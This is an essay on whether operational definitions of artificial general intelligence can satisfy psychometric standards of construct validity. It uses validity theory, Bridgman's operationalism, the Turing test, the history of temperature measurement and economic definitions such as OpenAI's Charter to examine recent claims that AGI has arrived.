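# Can operational definitions of general AI capability meet the standards of construct validity?

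## What construct validity asks of a definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad capability at or above human level. Several AI companies have made it their goal, and an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used it as a contractual trigger. To decide whether a particular system qualifies, somebody has to choose which tasks it must do, how well, and in comparison with which people. An operational definition specifies these choices by naming the test or measurement that determines whether a system qualifies. Psychologists judge such tests by their construct validity, which is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test's scores as a measure of the attribute it is named for, and using them as its makers propose.

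In September 2026 two of the best-known people in the industry announced AGI without making those choices. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary software by itself, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He did not say which definition. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the briefing. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, according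 to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), but his September post did not mention that test.

The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, found no definition, test or evidentiary threshold in the two statements (*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). Brockman did post that ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and works out their goals, was now "saturated", but he did not offer that score as a definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he admired Alan Turing for replacing the question of machine intelligence with an "operational definition", a conversation in which a person cannot tell the machine from a human. He also said that people have their own definitions of AGI and that it is "almost this blurry thing". Both executives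 may be right about Astra, but nobody can find out without a test, and two people who disagree about the model may only be using the word "AGI" differently.

### Some basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The model works on the tasks through a harness, the software that controls its memory, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. The harness can greatly affect the score. Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. General capability is a construct, so testers infer it from results they can observe, such as benchmark scores.

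A conceptual definition gives the meaning of a word, as when OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans the second phrase refers to, what the systems are smarter at, under what conditions, and with what tools and memory. An operational definition has to specify all of these, and two people who accept the same conceptual definition can specify them differently.

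Economists face the same step when they turn a concept into data. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, use the example of economic policy uncertainty. A researcher picks the concept, writes a rubric for what counts as an instance of it, and applies the rubric to thousands of newspaper articles, perhaps with a language model. Construct validity fails when the rubric misses the concept, even if it is applied flawlessly. Misapplying a sound rubric is a separate error. Dell and Rambachan add that AI has made rubrics easy to produce. A model can draft dozens, each drawing the boundary of the concept in a slightly different place, so a researcher who picks one is choosing which construct to measure as well as how to measure it, and the same is true of choosing among rival definitions of AGI.

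### Attributes with no agreed criterion

For a long time, psychologists held the simple view that a test was valid for whatever it predicted. An employer might ask applicants to manipulate blocks in order to predict how well they will do the job. On this view, the test is valid if its scores correlate with later job performance, which is the criterion, the independent measure against which the employer checks the test. When testers are interested in the tested behaviour itself, as with spelling, they can instead define the whole range of relevant items and sample from it.

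Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what research a test needs before publication, and found many tests that could not be validated against either a criterion or a body of content. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the committee's answer in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They wrote that construct validation is necessary whenever testers accept no criterion and no body of content as fully adequate to define the quality being measured. AGI meets this condition because there is no undisputed example on which to try out a test and no agreed list of tasks from which to draw a sample.

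Cronbach and Meehl thought that validating a test against a chosen criterion often gave the criterion more credit than it deserved. They imagined a researcher who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That observation is no better a sample of rigidity than the test, so there is no reason to judge the test by the rating. And if every criterion must be checked against a better one, the checking never ends.

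Their alternative was to look at a pattern of results. Suppose test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. That correlation is enough to show that X predicts sweating, but not that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might just as well measure academic ambition. Suppose the investigator also finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency caused by painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which counts against the ambition interpretation. Agreement with other measures of the same construct is called convergent evidence, and a lack of correlation with measures of different constructs is called discriminant evidence.

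The pattern rests on what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, the set of predicted relations between a construct, other constructs and observable results. In their view, defining a construct means stating the laws in which it occurs, at least some of which must involve things people can observe. Learning more about the construct means adding relations or making them more precise. The network also explains how two very different procedures can measure the same thing. Physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and the air in a room, although no single instrument measures both, because one theory connects the two measurements. The physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept means no more than the procedure used to measure it, so a strict follower of his would treat the two temperatures as separate concepts.

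The history of temperature measurement also gives reason for hope. People first judged temperature by touch. Mercury thermometers roughly agreed with touch, but they were more consistent. Observers using them agreed with one another, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why. Touch, the original criterion, came to be treated as a fallible indicator. Similarly, psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because it matched schoolteachers' judgement, and later trusted it over the teachers. A measure of AI capability could also start from people's impressions of clever machines and come to be trusted over them, but only if it revealed regularities of its own.

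Constructs also change as results come in. Cronbach and Meehl describe an imaginary tester whose subtests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and similarities all correlate, and who concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a test with coloured blocks and mimed instructions turns out to correlate with the rest, and the verbal interpretation fails. Validity is also a matter of degree. Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough bounds on it with squared correlations, which give the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the test's scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that draws on creativity, then creativity tentatively accounts for at least 36% of that variation,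 which puts its share between 36% and 84%.

A network can support a test's validity only for people who share it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Disputes over AGI have the same form. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI came with the first large language models because they could do an open-ended range of things, even if badly. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need. A benchmark that measured only breadth would satisfy Agüera y Arcas but not Bach, and improving the benchmark would not change that. Cronbach and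 Meehl require a test's author to state the network clearly enough that others can accept or reject it.

### Evidence for a reading of a score, and threats to it

The psychologist Samuel Messick later combined the older kinds of validity into one and listed the evidence that bears on it. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) summarise six aspects in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, and each has a counterpart in AI testing. Content evidence shows whether the tasks represent the construct. This evidence is often weak for AI because benchmark designers often use whatever data are available, as Freiesleben (2026) notes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Evidence about response processes concerns how a model produces its answers. A model that continues the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 with 21 may have worked out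 the rule, or it may be reproducing a famous series from its training text. Structural evidence concerns the scoring. A benchmark that averages mathematics, memory and vision into one number needs a theory of why the three belong together.

Generalisability concerns whether the result would hold with other tasks of the same sort, or under another harness. Peh and colleagues report that people's scores on performance tests depend heavily on which tasks they happen to get, so a dependable score takes many tasks. External evidence comes from relations with other measures. Freiesleben notes that some studies suggest language models combine very strong reasoning with very weak working memory, which fits badly with theories of human ability, in which the two go together. The last aspect is consequences, or what follows when people act on the scores. OpenAI slowed Astra's release for extra safety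 testing after determining that the model's hacking ability could reach the "critical" level in its own safety framework, and it restricted the strongest of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers. An error in that assessment would have meant either needless restrictions or too little protection against misuse.

Messick also named two threats to validity. Construct under-representation means that a test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, made this criticism of ARC-AGI-3 in Information Age, saying that it measures fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and how efficiently a system adapts, but leaves out many other parts of AGI. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something other than the construct. The standard example in AI is contamination,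 in which test items or close copies of them appear in a model's training data, so the score reflects memory of the answers. Established intelligence tests are especially exposed to this because their items have circulated for decades, which is one reason a long record of validity for people does not carry over to models.

Peh and colleagues give an example of the reverse problem, in which AI contaminates a test of people. Their test is meant to measure how well a job candidate works with an AI assistant, but a candidate can paste the whole task into the assistant and submit its reply. The score then measures the assistant. Messick used the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for anything that makes a test easier for people who lack the skill being tested.

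What counts as irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 percentage points, and the harness behind the higher score preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. If the construct is the capability of the complete system that a customer would use, preserved reasoning is part of it, and the lower score understates the capability. If the construct is what the model can do under the same conditions as every other developer's model, preserved reasoning is an advantage that the test should exclude. A definition of AGI that does not specify the harness therefore does not determine which score to use.

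Training aimed at a benchmark raises a similar question about the benchmark's validity. Cronbach and Meehl report an old way of answering it for school tests. A test that responds to coaching remains valid if the coaching also improves pupils' schoolwork, but it measures the construct poorly if only the scores improve. The equivalent for AI models is to check whether a gain on the benchmark comes with a gain on work that the training did not target.

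### From a score to a decision

A tester can't tell from a list of evidence when to stop collecting it or which gap would invalidate the conclusion. Michael Kane's version of validity theory, which Peh and colleagues adopt, organizes the evidence as an argument, a chain of inferences from the test-taker's performance to a decision. Suppose an accountancy firm tests a model on 200 tax returns to find out whether it can prepare them.

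The firm first scores the model by turning 200 completed returns into a number, which assumes that its marking catches the errors that matter. It then generalises from these returns to all returns of the same kind, which is justified only if the 200 are a fair sample and a second run would give much the same result. Next, it extrapolates from test returns to real work, where clients lose receipts and misremember dates. Finally, it makes a decision, perhaps to let the model file returns without review. Even good performance with real clients may not justify that decision, because a rare error could be ruinous and the firm has to weigh that risk against the savings.

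Each inference rests on its own assumptions and needs its own evidence. A thousand more test results would strengthen the generalisation but not the extrapolation. Announcements about AGI usually offer excellent evidence for the early inferences and very little for the later ones. Johnson makes nearly the same point about Astra, arguing that a high benchmark score can establish strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a fundamentally different category of intelligence.

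Validity is therefore a property of how test scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published in 2014 by the American Educational Research Association and two partner bodies, take this position, and Peh and colleagues still rely on that edition in November 2026. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes ARC-AGI-3, interpreted Astra's score on the test as meaningful progress towards generalisation but said expressly that it was not claiming AGI. The evidence may support the first interpretation of that score and not the second, so ARC-AGI-3 can be judged valid only for a specified interpretation or use.

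### Whether the attribute has to exist

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden thought that psychologists had made validity far too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in test scores. In their view, networks of correlations cannot establish this, however large the correlations are. They also did not think that psychology had networks rich enough to determine what its terms refer to. They objected that Messick's and Kane's approach was too broad because it made the ethics and consequences of using a test part of the question of what the test measures.

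The theory matters for AI because benchmark scores can correlate for reasons other than a shared general capability. Suppose ten benchmarks have all leaked into the training data of the largest models. Scores on the ten will rise together from model to model, as a network built around one general capability predicts, but the leak will be the cause. Correlations alone would not reveal this. A defender of networks can reply that the network should also include new, unpublished tasks, and that the leaked scores would fail to predict performance on them. That is a good reply, but it works by adding a test of what causes the scores.

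Taken strictly, though, Borsboom's condition would rule out measuring AI capability for now. Freiesleben considers whether research into the internal workings of models could meet it by finding the components that produce a capability. So far, he observes, this research has mostly isolated mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge and the addition of numbers. Nobody has found a component that corresponds to reasoning in general. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to conclude that only humans have measurable capabilities, because people use capability words to describe and predict what models do, and the words can serve that purpose whether or not they correspond to a hidden attribute. One could also identify a capability with the behaviour itself, but success at one kind of task does not cause success at another, so the theory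 would no longer be causal and would amount to a network.

He therefore returns to Cronbach and Meehl as a middle way between Borsboom's realism and what he sees as Kane's pragmatism, which explains how to defend an inference but offers little help in defining the construct. In his procedure, researchers specify the network before writing any test items. They state which tasks make up reasoning, for example, and how reasoning should relate to working memory or emotional intelligence. Then they build a benchmark for each task, and check that independent benchmarks of the same task agree and that scores predict the outcomes of interest. They combine the tasks into a capability score only after these checks, and then compare the correlations across models with the ones they predicted. This is easier with models than with human subjects, because running another benchmark on the same model is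 easy, while people will not take dozens of tests.

When prediction and data conflict, either the benchmark or the theory may be at fault, and no rule settles which. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is young. That choice is harder to defend because he also recommends borrowing the initial network from research on human abilities. If a model shows strong reasoning but weak working memory, the test may be bad, or abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may turn out to differ, but he starts from the human one because readers will take a word such as "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the researchers intended.

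His proposal is convincing about what capability terms mean but, as he acknowledges, incomplete about how they are used. He writes that the network approach would benefit from the tradition of Messick and Kane once scores have legal or ethical implications. The term AGI had legal implications early, because contracts depended on it before any network for it existed. A definition of AGI needs a network to establish what the scores mean and an argument in Kane's sense to justify decisions based on them. Borsboom's demand for causes is a useful check on both.

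Five questions follow for any definition of AGI, whether it tests paid work, the abilities psychologists measure in people, unfamiliar puzzles or long unsupervised projects. Which parts of general capability does it cover, and which does it leave out? What else affects the score, such as the harness, leaked test items or training aimed at the test? Does the score agree with other measures of general capability, and differ from measures of something else, such as the amount of computing spent on an answer? What does the score predict about work outside the test? Does it support the decision people base on it? A score good enough for comparing two models may be far from good enough for ending a contract or permitting a release.

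## Operationalism: defining a concept by how it is measured

Cronbach and Meehl assumed that a construct is more than any one test of it, so a test can fail to measure it. Operationalists deny this. They follow Bridgman in equating a concept with the procedure for measuring it, so in their view a specified test for AGI fully defines what AGI is. Few philosophers or psychologists now accept this as a theory of meaning, but operationalism began as a sensible response to a failure in physics that resembles the present trouble with AGI.

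### Bridgman's argument from relativity

At Harvard, Bridgman studied materials at pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ones. Hasok Chang, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Operationalism* (2009), finds it unsurprising that Bridgman then worried about concepts that nobody could measure. AI testers are in a similar position whenever models score close to 100% on a benchmark and they have to build a harder one.

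Bridgman's other reason was Einstein's analysis of time. Isaac Newton had defined absolute time by its properties, as something that flows evenly without regard to anything external. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) objected that nobody could be sure that anything with those properties exists. Physicists had also assumed that two events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein asked how anyone would find out. Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a moving train, and a person standing beside the track, halfway between the strikes, sees the two flashes together. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the front flash and away from the rear one, so she sees the front flash first. Light travels at the same speed for both observers, so she has to conclude that the front strike came first. Neither is mistaken, because whether two distant events are simultaneous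 depends on the observer's motion.

Bridgman thought physicists could have anticipated this possibility by asking which operations establish that distant events are simultaneous. They would have noticed that the operations involve an observer. He proposed defining concepts by operations from the start, so that "the concept is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". Nobody can specify an operation that measures absolute time, so he regarded statements about it as meaningless rather than false.

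Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house plot, a person lays down a rod, marks where it ends, moves it along and counts the moves. A surveyor with a large estate to measure does this for one base line only. He then sights distant points through a theodolite, an instrument for measuring angles, and calculates the remaining distances, assuming that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for light beams. Bridgman called the first concept of length "tactual" and the second "optical", and held that strictly they should have different names. He let physicists keep one name because nobody had detected a difference between the results where both methods work, which excludes the distances to stars. He warned that this was only a convenience and that more accurate instruments might reveal a difference.

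Two procedures for measuring length can give different results when the object is moving. One way to measure a tram is to jump aboard with a metre stick. Another is Einstein's procedure, in which observers beside the track with synchronised clocks mark where the two ends are at the same instant, then measure the distance between the marks. The results agree when the tram is standing still. At very high speeds, Einstein's procedure gives a shorter length, while the length measured on board stays the same. Someone who had measured only slow objects would have had no reason to distinguish the two lengths.

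The tram example is a good reason to take operationalism seriously in the case of AGI. In people, doing well on tests of ability correlates to some extent with learning quickly and doing well at work, so we have used the single word "intelligence" for all three. They may not go together in machines. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied rival definitions to the claim that generative AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, a definition based on task performance supported the claim, while definitions based on human cognitive abilities and on efficient learning did not. Economic definitions were inconclusive because there was too little data on whether AI was replacing labour. The particular verdicts carry little weight, since a single author chose and scored the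 definitions and models have improved greatly since. But the paper's comment that three of the leading definitions "are three quantities" agrees with Bridgman's view that different ways of measuring define different concepts.

### Intelligence as the tests test it

Psychologists had reached a similar position before Bridgman's book appeared. In 1923 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring offered this definition as a starting point. He had noticed that adults get much the same score when they repeat a test, and that people rank in roughly the same order when they take a different one. He thought that, until further observation justified a broader definition, testers should claim to measure only whatever produces these results.

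The narrow definition helped Boring answer public alarm over a report by US Army psychologists that the average American had a "mental age" of about 14. He replied that the figure meant only that the capacity measured by the tests stops growing in adolescence, much as height stops increasing at about 20. He saw no reason to doubt the skill of competent army surgeons who had scored low. But he wished psychologists had picked a more technical word, since "intelligence" ordinarily means much more than what the tests measured. A company that defined AGI as a score on its own benchmark would have the same problem when it announced the result, because the public would take "AGI" to mean more than the score.

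Stanley Smith Stevens, a student of Boring's, turned the idea into a programme in two papers of 1935. He wanted psychologists to define all their concepts by public, repeatable operations so that they would stop talking at cross purposes about "experience" and "sensation". Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, shows from archived drafts that Boring supplied some of the boldest phrases, including "the revolution to end the possibility of revolutions". The programme was very successful, and textbooks still teach students to define their variables operationally, but it didn't bring the rival schools together. Verhaegh finds that the Harvard psychologists mostly used operationism to justify approaches they already favoured and to attack their opponents. B. F. Skinner used it to defend the study of behaviour, and Boring to defend the measurement of sensation. The dispute over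 AGI could easily repeat this pattern, with each side producing a definition that is fully operational but favours the conclusion it already holds.

### Turing's substitute for a disputed question

The "operational definition" that Brockman praised was Alan Turing's imitation game. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from the question of whether machines can think. Turing replaced that question with a game rather than study how people use the word "think", which he compared to taking a Gallup poll. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", much as Bridgman had dismissed absolute time.

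Turing was not a strict operationalist. He admitted that "opinions will differ as to the appropriateness of the substitution" and spent much of the paper answering people who would reject it. A strict operationalist would not need to answer them, because on his view there is no prior concept for the game to fit. Turing also conceded that a machine might think very differently from people and lose the game for that reason. The entry on the test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science therefore treats success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and so not as a definition. It quotes Turing's own remark from 1952, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges does read the game as an operational definition, but Turing's text supports the encyclopedia's reading, and *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* makes the same point against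 Hodges.

Anyone who runs Turing's game has to settle details he left open, including its length and pass mark. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was human. The interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers had told the model to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% when they had not. With a pass mark of 50%, the model passes only with the persona. The result depends just as much on the pass mark. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, and some readers treat this as his standard. By that standard a machine has to be chosen as the human in only 30% of rounds, so GPT-4.5 passes even without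 the persona.

### Problems with the strict doctrine

A strict follower of Bridgman would say that the game with the persona and the game without it define two concepts, and that Astra's two scores under different harnesses measure two capabilities. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that concepts would then multiply endlessly, when science aims at a simple and unified account of nature. As Chang explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this objection is less damaging than it looks, because Bridgman only started with separate concepts and was willing to merge them given evidence. A prompt that doubles a model's success rate seems to justify his caution. But the description of a procedure is never complete. Bridgman admitted that physicists do not record the exact path of the measuring rod between positions, because experience has taught them that it makes no difference.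 Likewise, nobody would say that running the same AGI test on Tuesday and on Thursday defines two kinds of AGI. To decide which variations matter, a tester has to know something about what is being measured beyond the procedure itself.

A more serious problem is that a strict operational definition can't be wrong. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if the concept is nothing more than the procedure, it makes no sense to ask whether the procedure is valid. In March 2026, Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. A program could meet that definition by building such a company through one lucky trade in a rising market, even if it could do nothing else. Most people would object that luck is not general intelligence, and a strict operationalist could only reply that they must be talking about some other concept. Yet Huang would presumably understand the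 objection and might even accept it. People already mean something by "AGI", however vaguely, and they judge a proposed test by how well it fits that meaning.

Researchers who run such tests talk the same way. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports Bergen's view that the Turing test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", because the models won by making human mistakes, not by showing how much they knew. The journal version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), also raises doubts about how well the test measures intelligence. Those doubts would make no sense if "intelligence" simply meant passing the test.

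Strict operationalists also have no reason to prefer an improved test. Hempel noted that scientists often have to revise the criteria they first adopted for a concept. Suppose a laboratory defines AGI as a score of 95% on a benchmark and then finds that one in ten answers in the key is wrong. Under that key, a model could reach 95% only by reproducing some of the mistakes. Everyone would want to correct the key, but for the strict operationalist the corrected benchmark would define a new concept and would not measure AGI any better, because the old key was right by definition.

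### Operational definitions as provisional tools

Bridgman backed away from the strict doctrine. In 1938 he admitted that his statement equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and in 1953 he told a symposium that he had "created a Frankenstein". Even the 1927 book contains a more moderate idea. Nobody can directly observe the stress inside a solid body, but physicists can infer it through several physically distinct operations, and Bridgman took this to be what people mean when they call such a thing real. He did not think the electric field was real in this sense, because physicists could detect it only through the forces and charges they used to define it. By this standard, a general capability has a poor claim to be real if it appears only in the scores on one benchmark, and a better one if several very different procedures detect it.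 This is close to the convergent evidence that Cronbach and Meehl asked for nearly thirty years later.

The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that psychologists, too, used operational definitions more modestly than their slogans suggest. On her reading, an operational definition is a partial and provisional statement of which observations a researcher will treat as signs of the thing she is studying. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. He needed some way to control for hunger in his experiments, but he did not deny that it is a feeling.

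Green's (1992) *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* describes a standard classroom example in which a researcher with no direct measure of anger uses loudness of voice or blood pressure instead. The two measures conflict when a person has a quiet voice and high blood pressure. On the strict view, he is angry in one sense and calm in another, and there is nothing more to find out, whereas on Feest's view the conflict is a reason to examine both measures more closely. An AI laboratory could follow Feest's approach by using a benchmark as a working definition of AGI to compare this year's models, and replacing it when it starts giving strange results.

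Elina Vessonen, a philosopher who works on psychological measurement, defends a slightly more permissive view, a moderate operationalism. She would let researchers define a concept by a test if the definition is useful and respects what people commonly mean by the word. Huang's test would probably fail the second condition because of cases like the lucky trader. These replies make operational definitions respectable, but they give up operationalism's central claim because each relies on something beyond the measurement procedure.

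### How a thermometer can be wrong

Anyone checking a measurement has to use another measurement, so there may seem to be no standard beyond the procedure itself. The people who developed thermometers faced this problem and solved it gradually.

In the 18th century the English potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, where mercury boils away and glass melts. He based a scale on the shrinkage of clay at very high temperatures, setting zero at red heat and assuming that any further shrinkage was proportional to temperature. Since mercury boils below red heat, nothing connected his scale with the ordinary one. Chang remarks that an operationalist should have been content with a new procedure for a new range. But people wanted to know what Wedgwood's degrees meant in ordinary terms. Wedgwood therefore linked the two scales through the expansion of silver, which he could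 measure both near the top of the mercury scale and near the bottom of the clay scale. The conversion put his air furnace at 21,877°F, about twice as hot as the surface of the sun.

The chemist John Frederic Daniell argued, without relying on a better thermometer, that Wedgwood's figures were not believable. They put red heat at 1,077°F and the melting point of silver at about four and a half times that temperature. Daniell replied that anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew from experience that silver melts very soon after it turns bright red. The little extra fuel and draught this took could not account for such a large rise in temperature. He was right, since silver melts at about 1,760°F. His argument needed only rough beliefs, such as that fire heats things and that more heat takes more fuel. People had learned these from handling fire, and the beliefs held both below and above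 the temperature at which mercury thermometers stop working.

Ordinary thermometers needed checking too. Marking equal degrees on a mercury thermometer assumes that mercury expands evenly, and testing that directly requires a thermometer that is already trusted. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault set a weaker requirement, that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. He preferred air thermometers because they agreed well even when filled to different densities, while mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures.

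The concept of temperature changed along with the instruments used to measure it, and came to cover furnaces too hot to touch. People used imperfect instruments to find regularities, and used those regularities to correct the instruments.

### What AGI testers have and lack by comparison

AI testers have some of these advantages. They can run the same model repeatedly under identical conditions. They also have rough beliefs like Daniell's, such as that a system able to keep a firm's books for a year should be able to keep them for a month, and they can distrust a test whose results contradict these beliefs. But many of the beliefs come from experience with people. A student who writes a good essay about a novel has usually understood it, while a language model that writes one may not have. Fire works the same way above mercury's boiling point as below it, but the connections between abilities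 in people may not hold in machines.

Stable phenomena are also harder to find in AGI testing. Silver kept melting at the same temperature while chemists argued about thermometers, but a single change of prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. A model may also be out of use by the time researchers have explained a puzzling result from it. The tests disagree too, judging by the conflicting verdicts that Aguilera Briones found. AGI testers have no counterpart to the kinetic theory of heat, but that matters less for now, since Daniell needed dependable facts about silver and fuel but managed without the theory.

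Wedgwood could get a number from any fired piece of clay, but equal amounts of shrinkage did not correspond to equal steps in temperature. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, distinguishes constructing a procedure that produces numbers from showing that the attribute is a quantity. He complains that psychologists have adopted a definition of measurement that draws attention away from the second task. Stevens gave his own view in a line that heads Michell (2009), *A definition made to measure*: "Measurement is the business of pinning numbers on things." A benchmark measures AI models in that sense, but it does not follow that a model scoring 80% has twice the general capability of one scoring 40%, or that a rise from 40% to 60% is as large an improvement as a rise from 60% to 80%.

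The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that people mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a ruler because its results are numbers. He wrote that length and weight are different because people know how to separate them from an object's other qualities, whether the object is a soldier, a brick or a molecule of chlorine. A measure of general capability that compares AI with people would similarly have to pick out the same quality in an office clerk and a language model.

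### Settling a bet

People can agree on a procedure without solving any of these problems. Suppose that in 2020 two friends had bet on whether, by the end of 2026, interrogators would choose some machine over a real person in at least half of a series of five-minute games, with any prompt allowed. They would now know who had won. Tying a term entirely to a procedure makes strict operationalism a poor theory of meaning, but it helps here because the loser cannot avoid paying by arguing that the game measures humanlikeness and not thought. Companies that make AGI a trigger in a contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI once did, can settle whether it has been reached in the same way if they specify the procedure in detail. With GPT-4.5, leaving out either the prompt or the pass mark would have been enough to start a dispute.

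The friends owe each other money because they agreed to the terms, and neither has to show that the winning machine has any general capability. The terms do not bind people who never agreed to them. Aguilera Briones compares a definition of AGI written by a company that profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which outsiders have reason to distrust even if it is technically sound. A regulator who restricts a model because of its score cannot rely on a stipulated definition either, because she has to show that the score tracks the capability she wants to control.

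## Definitions based on economic work

A regulator who needs a score to track a real capability could start with work that people already pay for. Employers judge such work every day. An accountancy firm, for example, can tell whether a set of accounts is fit to send to a client without a theory of how the accountant's mind works, and it can hold a machine's accounts to the same standard. Many people who ask about AGI also want to know whether machines can do people's jobs. And because the economy covers a huge variety of tasks, each with a price, test designers can use it to decide which tasks to include and how much each should count.

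In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that humans ordinarily do (quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*). He proposed measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs they can do. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a system that works only at a computer would fail the test.

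### The wording of OpenAI's Charter

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's newer principles put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but people still argue over the Charter's definition, and nearly every word of it is open to interpretation.

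"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that drafts contracts a lawyer then has to check line by line. The term doesn't specify how much checking is too much, and firms check the work of human employees too.

"Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average person, the average worker in the occupation or the best one. Performance could also be judged on quality or on value for money. A client may prefer a passable AI-made logo for ten cents to a good human-made one for $200, in which case the AI outperforms the designer on value but not on quality.

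"Most" presumably means more than half, but it could be half of all jobs, tasks, hours or wages. A system could do most work by one of these measures and none by another. For example, a system that did 60% of the tasks in every occupation would do most tasks but no job in full.

"Economically valuable work" includes roofing and cleaning as well as office work. It's less clear whether it includes looking after one's own children, which is valuable but unpaid. The economic value of different kinds of work also changes over time, and the Charter doesn't specify a date.

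### Profit as a measure

Lawyers need a firmer definition than this, and the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly had one. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes a December 2024 report in The Information that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the agreement combined this figure with a version of the Charter's definition that referred to "commercially valuable work".

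Using profit as the measure avoids arguments about what "most" means, because accountants can count it. But profit depends on much besides capability. If two companies sell equally capable models, competition may push the price down towards the cost of running them, so that neither company earns much even though their customers benefit enormously. A company with the same model and no rival could charge far more, and it would sell more if it already had a billion users or if its software came installed on every office computer. A company could also earn $100 billion from a system that was superb at placing advertisements and could do nothing else.

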